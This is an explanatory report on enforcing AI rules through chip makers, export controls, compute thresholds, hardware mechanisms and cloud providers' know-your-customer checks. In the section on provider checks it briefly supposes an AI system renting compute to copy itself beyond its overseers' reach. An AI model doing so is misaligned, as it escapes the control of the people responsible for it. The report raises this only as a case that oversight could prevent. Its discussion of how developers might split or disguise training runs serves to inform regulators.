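# Enforcing AI rules through chip makers and data-centre operators

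## How AI chips reach the people who use them

Governments can enforce AI rules through the companies that design, make, sell and house the chips AI runs on, and perhaps through functions inside the chips themselves. An AI chip is a processor built for the large amount of arithmetic AI requires, such as Nvidia's H100, the most widely used model of 2023 and 2024, or the company's later Blackwell line. Some rules of this kind are already law. The United States, for example, has required licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Others, such as a chip that slows down or stops when its permit expires, are still research proposals. A chip changes hands many times, and what a government can demand depends a good deal on who has it at the time.

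### Compute, training and use

Compute is the processing power used to train or run an AI model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists compute, data and algorithms as the technical inputs to AI. Regulators look to hardware mainly because chips are physical objects that somebody has to manufacture, ship and plug in, whereas data, algorithms and finished models are information that people can copy at almost no cost.

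Developers measure the total compute of a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. The totals are so large that they are written as powers of ten, such as 10^25, which is a one followed by 25 zeros. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second would need more than a thousand years to perform 10^25 of them, while ten thousand such chips running continuously at full speed would need about 39 days.

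A model learns from data during training, which takes more compute than any other part of development. Training often uses thousands of chips, linked so that they work as a single machine. The developer then runs the finished model to answer questions, write code or make images, which engineers call inference. A single answer takes very little compute, but many copies of the model run at once for as long as the product has customers. The same chips can generally handle both training and inference.

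### From the designer to the developer

Nvidia starts by designing a chip's circuits and writing its firmware, the built-in software that starts the chip and controls its basic functions. Nvidia and its main rivals, Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei, account for the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity, according to *AI Chip Sales*, a database that the research group Epoch AI compiles from company accounts and analysts' estimates. Nobody holds a chip at the design stage, so a regulator's demands would concern the product itself, such as requiring the designer to declare its performance, keep it below a limit or build in some function. The designer has to provide at this stage for anything the chip will later be able to report about its location or workload.

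Nvidia sends its chip designs to a contract factory for manufacture, usually one owned by Taiwan's TSMC. The factory prints the finest circuit patterns with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. Few firms can do this work. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts TSMC's share of contract chipmaking revenue at 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, against 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for China's SMIC. Those figures include phone chips and other products, so they are only a rough guide to AI chips. After the silicon is made, TSMC or a specialist packaging company joins it to high-bandwidth memory, fast memory that sits beside the processor and is in short supply.

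The factory and the packager are the first to hold a physical chip, and US law already places duties on them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, set out these duties in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). A factory that wants to ship an advanced processor must presume that it is a controlled data-centre chip. The factory can rebut this presumption in two ways. A designer approved or authorised by BIS can vouch for the chip's performance, or the factory or an approved packager can attest that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion). This limit rises from 2027 for chips without high-bandwidth memory. The customer's own assurance counts only if the customer is an approved or authorised designer.

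Next, server makers mount the chips in machines with memory, storage, networking and cooling. They own the chips for a while, and a regulator could require them to record each chip's serial number, the machine it went into and who bought that machine. US controls also cover any computer that contains a controlled chip.

Some buyers deal with the server maker, and others go through a distributor, who may sell to another distributor in another country. While the chip is in a warehouse or a shipping container, the regulator can follow it only through paperwork. A government can require each seller to find out and report who the buyer is, who owns the buyer and where the goods are going. The concern at this stage is diversion, which happens when a legally sold chip is moved to a place or user for which it was not authorised. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced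 Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, cites a higher-than-normal risk of diversion and requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with a US headquarters or a US parent are exempt in those countries if the seller files reports.

Most chips end up in large data centres, where they run for several years. Ownership at this stage is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's stock in May 2026 at the equivalent of around 20 million H100s. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is doubling about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

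A compute provider is a company that runs data centres and rents out AI chips. It houses the hardware and deals directly with the customers who use it. A regulator could require providers to establish who customers are before serving them (a know-your-customer rule), report very large jobs, or cut a customer off. Providers already record some of the information these rules would call for. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that an operator knows how many chips a customer uses, of what type and when, and how much internet traffic passes through. Inference needs constant traffic to and from users, while training mostly reads data stored on site, so the two produce different traffic patterns, which the operator can see without looking at the customer's files.

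The developer is last in the chain, and may own the chips or rent them. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute on long-term cloud contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Google, by contrast, designs its own AI chips, owns them and trains its own models on them, although Epoch AI (2026) noted in April that Google's partner Broadcom planned to start selling the chips to outside developers such as Anthropic. A regulator can require a developer to provide information that nobody further up the chain has, such as what a training run was for, how much compute it took and how the model behaved in tests. Renting has been an awkward case for export law because a developer who rents never holds a chip.

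### How export controls work

An export control is a requirement to get a government licence before sending certain goods to certain places or people. In the United States, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS authority over these licences. This authority covers exports from the United States, as well as later re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a country. The foreign direct product rule extends it to goods that foreign factories make with American technology, so a chip that never leaves Asia can still need a US licence.

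BIS defines the chips by performance and leaves brand names out of it. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) it brought in controls on advanced chips, which fall in category 3A090, and on computers that contain them, in category 4A090. The main measure is now total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × MacTOPS × the bit length of the numbers it multiplies. MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second, and the factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately. A chip that does 150 trillion steps a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800, and so does one that does 300 trillion on 8-bit numbers. A TPP of 4,800 or more puts a chip in the top class, 3A090.a. So does a TPP of 1,600 or more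 if the chip's performance density, its TPP divided by the area of its silicon in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. Without the density test, a designer could presumably split one large processor into several small ones to stay below the threshold. A lower class, 3A090.b, covers weaker data-centre chips, and 3A090.c covers high-bandwidth memory.

Whether a licence requirement works as a ban largely depends on how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews applications. Until January 2026, BIS presumed it would refuse licences for advanced chips going to China. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) under 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, including Nvidia's H200. Licences can also carry conditions. Under the 2026 policy, an independent American laboratory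 must test samples from each shipment, sales of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of its sales to US customers, and the Chinese recipient must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

Exporters need a licence to sell AI chips to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, wherever the buyer takes delivery. In guidance issued in May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters to keep applying for these licences.

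BIS concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network fell outside the export regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Under that interpretation, a Chinese company could rent chips that it could not buy, as long as they were in a third country. The November 2026 rule restricts this by requiring exporters to obtain a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies from China, Macau or the embargoed countries. About 570 chips with a TPP of 21,000 would reach that figure. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), separate sites count as one if their operator networks them to work as a unit, and data centres already serving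 such customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. The firm also calls some of BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier rentals contestable.

### Compute thresholds

Export controls apply to hardware, whereas a compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a model is subject to legal duties, whoever owns the chips. The best-known threshold, in the European Union's AI Act, is 10^25 FLOP. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than that has "high impact capabilities" and poses a systemic risk. The model's developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents, in addition to meeting the duties that apply to all general-purpose models.

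In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold ten times higher, requiring developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. It also required reports on computing clusters with fast links between machines and a capacity of more than 10^20 operations a second, and it directed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

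Both thresholds rely on the developer's own count. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no independent technical means of checking that count in the EU, the United States or Britain. Ansari also observed that a fixed number soon becomes outdated when the compute behind leading models doubles about every six months. BIS's new limit for data centres applies to the speed of the hardware made available to a customer, whatever the customer does with it, whereas a FLOP threshold applies to the arithmetic done over a whole training run.

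### Four kinds of rule

Hardware might help to enforce rules on who may buy a chip, where the chip is, what it computes and whether it runs at all. Rules on who may buy require no special function in the chip, because sellers check names, owners and destinations before shipping. Export controls have worked this way from the start. The other rules apply after delivery, when the seller is no longer involved, so proposals for enforcing them turn to hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions in a chip, its firmware or its enclosure that help to check or enforce a rule.

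Most of these mechanisms depend on cryptographic keys. A private key is a long secret number that the manufacturer can store in a chip so that outsiders cannot easily read it. The chip uses the key to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key, which is not secret, can confirm that the chip signed a message and that nobody has altered it since. An attestation is a signed message about the chip's identity or the software it is running.

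The signature shows that the reply came from the right chip, but not where the chip is, so location verification needs further evidence, such as the time a reply takes to arrive. Rules about what a chip computes require workload verification, which means checking what the chip has been used for, if possible without seeing the user's data. An H100 already collects some of the data this needs, through internal counters for its operations, memory accesses and power consumption. But Nvidia put the counters there for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined cheat because they are accessible through the firmware.

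A rule about whether a chip runs at all would use an operating licence, a time-limited cryptographic permit without which the chip slows down or stops. The regulator or manufacturer signs each permit with a private key, and the chip checks it with the matching public key before continuing. In one design that Ansari describes, the permit grants a set amount of computation, which is used up as the chip runs. Many small circuits across the chip check the permit independently, so disabling one would not unlock the others.

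## The case for enforcing AI rules through hardware

Supporters of hardware enforcement say that a government that wants to limit what AI developers do needs some part of the process that it can observe and, if necessary, stop. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues, a group of nineteen researchers from OpenAI, several universities and policy institutes, argued that compute suits this purpose much better than data, algorithms or finished models.

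### Why chips are easier to govern than software

The argument rests on four properties of compute. It is detectable, because building and running leading models takes thousands of specialised chips in large data centres that use a lot of power. It is excludable, because a government can keep a chip from a particular buyer or take it away, which it cannot easily do with a file. It is quantifiable, because engineers can measure a chip's speed and officials can count chips. Finally, a few companies dominate several steps of the supply chain, so a rule that binds them affects nearly every large buyer.

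The case for enforcing AI rules through hardware depends on a link between compute and what AI can do. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) estimated that the compute used to train leading systems had grown by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. They also cited scaling laws, which show that a model's performance on its training task improves predictably as developers use more compute. If the most capable models are generally the ones that took the most compute, a regulator who watches the largest users of chips is also watching the developers of those models.

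Some of the four properties are weaker than others. Officials can measure what a chip is capable of, but measuring what it has done is harder. Excludability also weakens after a sale, because a government can stop a chip already running in a foreign data centre only with the cooperation of somebody there or through some function in the chip itself.

### A training run of 10^26 FLOP

An example shows why supporters think large training runs are hard to hide. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10^26 FLOP, the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 order, on chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. That is about 40% of an H100's peak speed on 16-bit numbers, because chips in a large run spend part of their time waiting for data from one another.

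10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so the run takes about 2.9 million chip-days. One chip would need nearly 8,000 years, so the developer needs about 32,000 chips to finish in 90 days.

H100 servers usually hold eight chips, so this developer has to buy or rent around 4,000 servers and connect them with fast networking equipment. Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 watts, so the chips alone would draw about 22 megawatts, roughly as much as 18,000 American homes. Cooling and networking would add to that. Nvidia or a server maker would see the order, an electricity company would have to supply the power, and many engineers and builders would know about the site. Heim and colleagues were describing this scale when they wrote that nobody can acquire or use tens of thousands of advanced chips without being noticed.

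The developer could make the run less conspicuous by spreading it over a full year, which would require only about 7,900 chips. It could also use faster chips or divide the work among several sites, although the sites would then have to exchange large amounts of data.

Growth in the number of chips is probably a bigger problem for the argument. Those 32,000 chips are less than 0.2% of the world's stock of about 20 million H100 equivalents. To rule out a secret cluster of this size by comparing sales records with known sites, an inspector would have to account for more than 99.8% of the stock. A developer might not need a secret site, because it could do a run of this size in a known data centre that normally serves chatbot users. Such a building is easy to find, but its size doesn't show whether the chips are training one large model, training many small ones or answering questions.

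### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues describe three things governments could do with compute and give examples of each, without recommending any particular policy. They disagreed considerably about which of the examples, if any, would be desirable.

Visibility means knowing who is developing and using advanced AI. Governments can already estimate a company's or country's capabilities from public information about its chips. They could also require cloud providers and developers to report large amounts of training compute, or set up an international register of AI chips. In the example above, a regulator with access to a register could see that one company had 32,000 chips at a single site and ask what they were for. Sastry and colleagues also suggest monitoring how chips are used while protecting users' privacy, which would take more technical work.

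Allocation means influencing who gets compute and for what purpose. Export controls do this by withholding chips, but a government can also give compute away. Heim and colleagues mention the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a pilot programme that provides researchers with compute, and suggest that public compute could support work on clean energy, health or defences against the misuse of AI. They also raise a more unusual idea, in which a group of governments would buy a large reserve of chips and release more or less of its capacity to the economy to speed up or slow down AI progress in general. The reserve would have to be very large to make much difference today, because five American companies own most of the world's AI compute.

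Enforcement means preventing or responding to violations. One proposal for preventing them would limit the connections between chips. Training a leading model requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, while many useful jobs need only a few chips. A manufacturer could therefore sell chips that communicate at high speed with a small number of neighbours and only slowly with others. The buyer could still run many ordinary applications but would struggle to combine the chips for a very large training run. Heim and colleagues presented this as a more targeted alternative to banning exports of the chips, and acknowledged that no such chip existed in 2024.

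They called another of their proposals more speculative. Several parties, such as a developer, its government and an international body, would share control of a "start switch" for the riskiest training runs. A run could begin only if enough of them approved it with their cryptographic keys. The proposal's stated precedent is the permissive action link, a lock on nuclear weapons that requires more than one authorised person to open it. Operating licences and other off-switches are related ideas.

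Hardware enforcement can prevent damage, while fines and lawsuits generally come after it. A developer who never gets the chips, or whose chips will not start, cannot carry out the forbidden run. Heim and colleagues consider such advance restrictions appropriate only for some harms, such as a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for. For most misuse of AI, they prefer ordinary penalties.

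### Limits that the proponents accept

Supporters of compute governance acknowledged its weaknesses from the beginning. Better algorithms and faster chips steadily reduce the hardware a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. Heim and colleagues answered that if additional compute continues to improve models, the few developers with the most compute will still build the best ones, and governments can still find those developers. This answer works for rules about the most advanced models, but it helps much less with a rule meant to keep a particular dangerous ability out of everyone's reach, because that ability will eventually need only a modest number of chips.

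Some dangerous models may never need much compute. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, outperformed humans at its task after training with less than 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the total in the worked example. A threshold low enough to catch a harmful specialised model of that size would also catch many harmless ones. Sastry and colleagues add that strict controls give buyers a reason to smuggle chips or evade the rules, and other countries a reason to build their own supply chains.

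The same paper warns that controls can cause harm even when they work as intended. Monitoring can expose personal data or trade secrets, and whoever controls access to compute gains power that a government or company could abuse. Heim and colleagues raise concerns about civil liberties and authoritarian regimes, and concede that "some things are better ungoverned."

Both works therefore recommend restricting controls to industrial quantities of AI chips, exempting small users and other kinds of computing. They also call for privacy-preserving technology, regular reviews of thresholds and legal safeguards such as judicial review. The restriction to large users is much of what makes the proposal acceptable. A rule that applies above 10^26 FLOP would affect a small number of companies, but not students or most businesses. Supporters can keep exempting small users only as long as the dangerous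 work requires industrial quantities of chips.

### From inspections to treaties

Sastry and colleagues credit Tim Hwang, writing in 2018, as one of the first to draw attention to the role of computing power in AI governance. The American export controls of October 2022 then showed that a government could restrict AI chips, although the controls covered who received the chips and not how they were used.

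Yonadav Shavit, then a doctoral student at Harvard, took up this second problem in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023; Chinchilla is a DeepMind language model). Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save evidence of the training they are doing, which inspectors could later check against the developer's records. Governments would also track the supply of chips so that nobody could build up a large uninspected stock. Shavit meant the system to help governments enforce their own laws and to let countries check each other's compliance with a future agreement.

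The case for hardware evidence is perhaps strongest in an agreement between rivals. Suppose that the United States and China would both rather forgo a certain kind of AI system than race to build it. Each might still refuse to stop, because the worst outcome for either is to stop alone while the other carries on in secret. A promise is not enough to remove this fear, and inspecting software doesn't help much either. Neither country would let the other's inspectors read its most valuable code, and an inspector who read some of it could not know whether another copy was running elsewhere. Chips are easier to check because inspectors can count, seal or visit them, and might establish how much computation a site has done without learning the details.

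The evidence also has to arrive in time. In the worked example, the forbidden run lasts 90 days, so an inspector who visits every 30 days would find it when it was at most a third complete, if the inspector knew about the site and could recognise the run. The other country would then have about two months to protest or respond before the model was finished.

Supporters often compare hardware enforcement with the control of nuclear material, and Sastry and colleagues devote an appendix to the analogy between compute and uranium. Both are physical inputs that a state needs in quantity, and both have large civilian uses. An important difference is that an inspector can measure how enriched a sample of uranium is, whereas a chip that has trained a forbidden model looks the same as one that has not, unless somebody has arranged for it to keep a record. This is why Shavit and later researchers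 put so much effort into ways of producing such records.

In 2025, Haydn Belfield, a co-author of both 2024 works, proposed a set of institutions based on the nuclear comparison. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would monitor countries' domestic rules for advanced AI. A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would help enforce those rules by barring a country from importing advanced chips unless the agency had certified its rules. The agreement would turn export controls, which the United States now uses against a rival, into a condition that any country could meet. It would have less influence over a country that can make good chips itself.

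Two other reports from 2025 examined how such agreements might work technically. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, described six largely independent methods of checking large-scale AI development. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three depend on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. The methods deliberately overlap so that a state need not rely on the chip alone if it suspects the other side of tampering with its chips, or suspects that an American chip is being used for spying. The report cautioned that many of the necessary technologies still had to be built or tested against serious attempts to defeat them. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Ben Harack and colleagues, was somewhat more optimistic, concluding that states could probably verify many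 agreements without speculative advances in technology.

### From better export controls to a verified pause

Supporters of hardware enforcement want quite different things from it, and evidence for a modest proposal may give little support to an ambitious one.

The more modest proposals aim to make existing export controls work better, mainly by detecting diverted chips. Better sales records, or chips that help to confirm their own location, could help a regulator do this without revealing anything about the owner's work. The exporting country can act largely alone, and even partial success, such as halving the number of chips smugglers get, would be useful.

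Licensed training has more requirements. A developer would need permission before starting a run above some threshold, and a data-centre operator or the chips themselves would check for it. The regulator would then need to know roughly how much compute a customer is using for a single model, even if the customer splits the work among several accounts or data centres. Other countries with large data centres would need similar rules, or developers could move their training abroad.

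A verified pause is the most demanding version. In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that opposes the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty to be led by the United States and China. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. The thresholds are low because the researchers want to halt progress towards superintelligence, not merely supervise the largest projects, but this makes detection far harder. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 320 of the chips in the worked example for 90 days, and those chips would fit into 40 servers in an ordinary commercial building. The argument that large runs are hard to hide doesn't apply at this scale, so enforcing the treaty would mean tracking nearly all AI chips, including the millions that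 companies have already installed. Partial success is also worth less here than in export control, because a single hidden project might defeat the purpose.

The proposals share some equipment. A chip that can report its location to BIS could also report it to treaty inspectors, and a register set up to catch smugglers would be a useful starting point for counting chips under a treaty.

### Proposals in Congress

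The most ambitious goals for AI rules have reached the US Congress, but mostly without plans to enforce them through hardware. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently prohibit AI that surpasses humans in most areas or could lead to humanity's destruction or loss of power. Work on advanced AI would stop until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and clear rules. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), "advanced" means trained with at least 10^25 operations, and after the pause any company that builds or sells such systems would need a charter from the department. Companies would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release, according to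 Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

These duties apply to the people who make or release AI. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their plan, includes no duty on chip makers or data-centre operators. It covers chips only indirectly, by listing export controls among the policies for preventing superintelligence in other countries. A data-centre company might conceivably be liable under another part of the bill. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill also forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six "precursor" traits, and an operator that stores a customer's model could arguably possess it. One of the traits is the capacity to automate AI research, which the sponsors believe current models already have.

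The omission matters because somebody has to find out when a developer passes 10^25 FLOP. Reaching that threshold takes about 3,200 of the chips in the worked example running for 90 days, a tenth of the earlier number. The new department could rely on developers to report themselves, with prison sentences of up to 20 years as a deterrent, or it could write rules that require information from data centres. A 2025 Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, also defines advanced systems by their training compute but sets the threshold at 10^26, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. The bill would have the Department of Energy run a programme to evaluate these systems.

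Sanders had acted on hardware more directly in an earlier bill, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which he introduced in March. It would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes legislation to protect the public from the dangers of AI. According to Legisletter's *S. 4214*, it would also ban exports of chips, servers and networking equipment for AI data centres or large-scale training to countries without comparable rules. This resembles Belfield's idea of making access to chips conditional on a country's laws. Within the United States, though, the bill would restrict only new buildings, and companies could still use their existing chips as they like. Its aims are also wider than AI safety. Later laws would have to address problems including electricity prices, job losses and the environment before construction could resume,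 according to *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, an article republished by the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders.

Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the September bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Casar has since suggested a narrower bill for the new Congress, aimed at AI that designs and builds better AI, and told an interviewer that it might attract Republican support.

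Casar also said that some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department to seek such an agreement, for which hardware evidence would be hard to avoid. Roll Call reported that Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards" during President Xi's visit to Washington that week. The day before the bill appeared, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the country that wins the race to superintelligence "wins", and again rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

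## The case for working through data-centre operators

To enforce a law that applies above a compute threshold, somebody has to notice when a developer crosses the threshold. If the developer rents its chips, the data-centre operator already knows much of what a regulator would ask, because it bills the customer by the chip and the hour. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argued on these grounds that compute providers should act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, as banks and airlines do under other laws. An airline checks who its passengers are, keeps records of them and refuses to carry some of them, without the government having to build anything into the aircraft.

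A provider also keeps control of its chips, while an exporter loses control once it sells them. Egan and Heim (2023) point out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that a buyer can combine chips from many small orders into one large cluster, whereas a company that rents out the same chips knows how much each customer uses and can end the service at any time. For this reason, they advised against banning Chinese customers from American clouds altogether. They expected a ban to push those customers towards Chinese chips or other countries' providers, and preferred monitoring them and restricting only the largest users.

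There is a practical advantage too, since providers could start with the chips they have now.

### What a provider would do

Egan and Heim borrowed the know-your-customer rule from banking. Before renting out enough chips to train a leading model, a provider would ask for proof of incorporation, the names of the directors and the purpose of the work. It would also have to identify the beneficial owners, meaning the people who control the company or own at least a quarter of it, because a banned organisation could otherwise rent through a shell company. The provider would then check the names against official registers and the US Entity List, which names foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply with controlled goods. The provider could be required to alert the government if a customer's funding was unclear or if the customer requested far more compute than leading models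 normally take. Egan and Heim mention that these checks could also stop an AI system from renting computers to copy itself onto.

Keeping records would require little more of providers than they already do for billing and maintenance. After an accident or crime involving an AI model, the records could help investigators find out who trained it and where. Heim and colleagues propose letting providers keep most of this information private and release it only when the law requires, for instance under a warrant.

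A regulator may want to hear about very large jobs before they finish. If a developer told its provider that it was training several small models, the provider would check whether the pattern of use fitted that description. If it did not, the provider would ask for an explanation and report the developer if it did not give a good one.

Providers already cut off customers for unpaid bills or breaches of contract. They could also slow a job down while the regulator investigates, or refuse to start a run above the threshold until the developer proves it has notified the government. They cannot easily switch off a particular model, because they don't normally know which models a customer is running. Cutting off the account also stops the customer's lawful work, so a mistake could be expensive, and Heim and colleagues want customers to have a right of appeal.

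The same paper also gives providers the job of protecting models from theft. It judged that if both the provider and the customer were careful, their security would probably stop opportunistic attackers but not a state-backed hacking group.

### What a provider can see

Heim and colleagues read the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six of them between October 2023 and February 2024. The information they found falls into five groups.

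| Information | Examples | What it helps to establish | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Names, bank details, internet addresses | Who is renting | Yes, much of it |
| Billing records | Type and number of chips, hours rented | The most compute a customer could have used | Hardly or not at all |
| Measurements of the cluster | Power use, traffic between servers | The kind and amount of work | To some extent, probably at a cost in speed |
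| Measurements inside each server | How busy the processors and their memory are | The kind and amount of work | To some extent, probably at a cost in speed |
| The customer's files | Code, training data | What exactly the customer is training or running | Providers do not normally look |

Providers already collected the first three kinds, and some collected the fourth.

Billing records give an upper limit on a customer's compute. The 10^26 FLOP run in the earlier example used about 69 million chip-hours. At an H100's peak speed, those hours would yield about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, of which the developer got 40%. A provider with only billing records would have to guess this percentage, and a large enough error could put a customer on the wrong side of a threshold. Counters inside the chips would give a more accurate estimate. Power readings also help, although a chip's power use does not rise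 in exact proportion to the work it does.

Even with an exact total of computing hours, a provider could not tell whether they all went into a single model, so it also has to work out what kind of job it is hosting.

### Telling training from other work

The first sign of a large training run is the hardware a customer orders. In 2024, a customer who wanted tens of thousands of AI chips with fast links between them was probably planning one. Once the run started, the provider would expect the chips to be busy almost constantly and the servers to exchange data with each other in regular patterns, but to have little traffic with the internet.

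Heim and colleagues cite some evidence that software can recognise such patterns. The MIT Supercloud Dataset contains measurements from more than 3,000 jobs run on AI chips. Classifiers trained on it were 95% accurate at telling apart jobs that used ten different model architectures, the basic designs of AI models. This shows that hardware measurements carry a lot of information about a job. However, the classifiers did not have to separate training from inference, so their accuracy does not show how often a provider would recognise a reportable training run. Studies of other kinds of high-performance computing reached similar accuracy, some of them using power consumption alone.

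A commercial data centre would be a harder setting. In these studies, nobody tried to disguise a job, and researchers mostly ran the labelled jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, with more uniform software and data than real customers use.

An error rate of 5% would also be a problem if large training runs were rare. Suppose a provider checked 1,000 large jobs, ten of them reportable, with a classifier that was wrong 5% of the time in either direction. It would catch nine or ten of the reportable jobs and wrongly flag about 50 others, so roughly five out of six flags would be false.

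For this reason Heim and colleagues sketch a process that supplements a classifier with customer declarations and checks by staff. A provider first lists the few hardware set-ups it offers that could train a leading model, then collects examples of different jobs on each. It asks every customer who wants one of these set-ups to declare what it is for. The software compares the declaration with the measurements, and staff follow up doubtful cases. The provider would have to repeat the process as chips and training methods changed.

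A customer could hide a training run by using unusual number formats, adding internet traffic or leaving part of each chip idle, but these tricks waste compute. If they wasted a fifth of the chips' useful work, the training run in the example would need about 87 million chip-hours instead of 69 million. The extra compute might deter a company, though perhaps not a government that badly wanted the model.

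### Splitting a run among providers

A customer can also avoid attention by using several providers. Suppose each provider must report any customer who uses more than a quarter of the 69 million chip-hours, or about 17 million. A developer who divides the run evenly among five providers uses about 14 million at each, so none of them has to report it.

Banks have faced the same tactic. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, and some customers responded by splitting up their deposits. This is called structuring, and Congress has made it a crime.

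How to catch a split training run depends on how the developer splits it. The developer could use the providers in turn, renting all 32,000 chips from the first for 18 days, then saving the partly trained model and moving it to the next. The total computing power used at each provider would stay below the threshold, but 32,000 chips working together would be conspicuous from the first day. Heim and colleagues recommend also counting the computing power a customer uses at one time, and a rule that did so would catch this.

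The developer's other option is to use all five providers at once, with about 6,400 chips at each for 90 days. Exchanging a lot of data between sites would make training slower and harder, but no single provider would see an unusually large customer. Sharing only the reports that the law already required would not help, because none of the five would have one. The providers would have to exchange records of much smaller customers, perhaps everyone above one million chip-hours, and add up the totals for each beneficial owner. This would fail if the developer had set up five companies with five false owners, so sharing also depends on reliable identity checks.

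Egan and Heim warn that American antitrust law may restrict such exchanges between competitors, and ask the government for guidance on what the law allows. Providers could presumably avoid much of this problem by sending their figures to a government office to be added up.

Heim and colleagues thought that a well-chosen threshold would discourage developers from splitting training runs among providers. Each new generation of models then took about ten times as much compute as the last. If the reporting threshold were set just above the existing models, a developer would have needed more than ten providers to keep every share of a next-generation run below it, and few companies had the capacity to run a share. This looks less reassuring now, because a share of 6,400 H100s is about 0.03% of the world's stock in 2026, and a developer who can improve a model without a tenfold increase in compute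 needs fewer providers.

### The American rules since 2023

When Egan and Heim wrote in 2023, American cloud companies had no duty to verify who was renting advanced AI chips from them. President Biden's October 2023 order sought to impose one, but only for foreign customers, because it relied on emergency powers over dealings with foreigners.

The Commerce Department proposed rules in January 2024. According to Heim and colleagues, American providers and their foreign resellers would have had to run customer identification programmes and report large training runs by foreign customers. The government could also have ordered them to cut off foreign customers with a record of malicious cyber activity, but not customers whose models only might be dangerous. The identity checks would have covered every foreign customer, however small, and critics objected that they would do little against hackers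 while harming privacy and American providers' sales. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that contained the instruction to collect reports on training runs.

A broader attempt to control foreign data centres also failed. In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that sorted countries into tiers. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally removed most of it in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster report.

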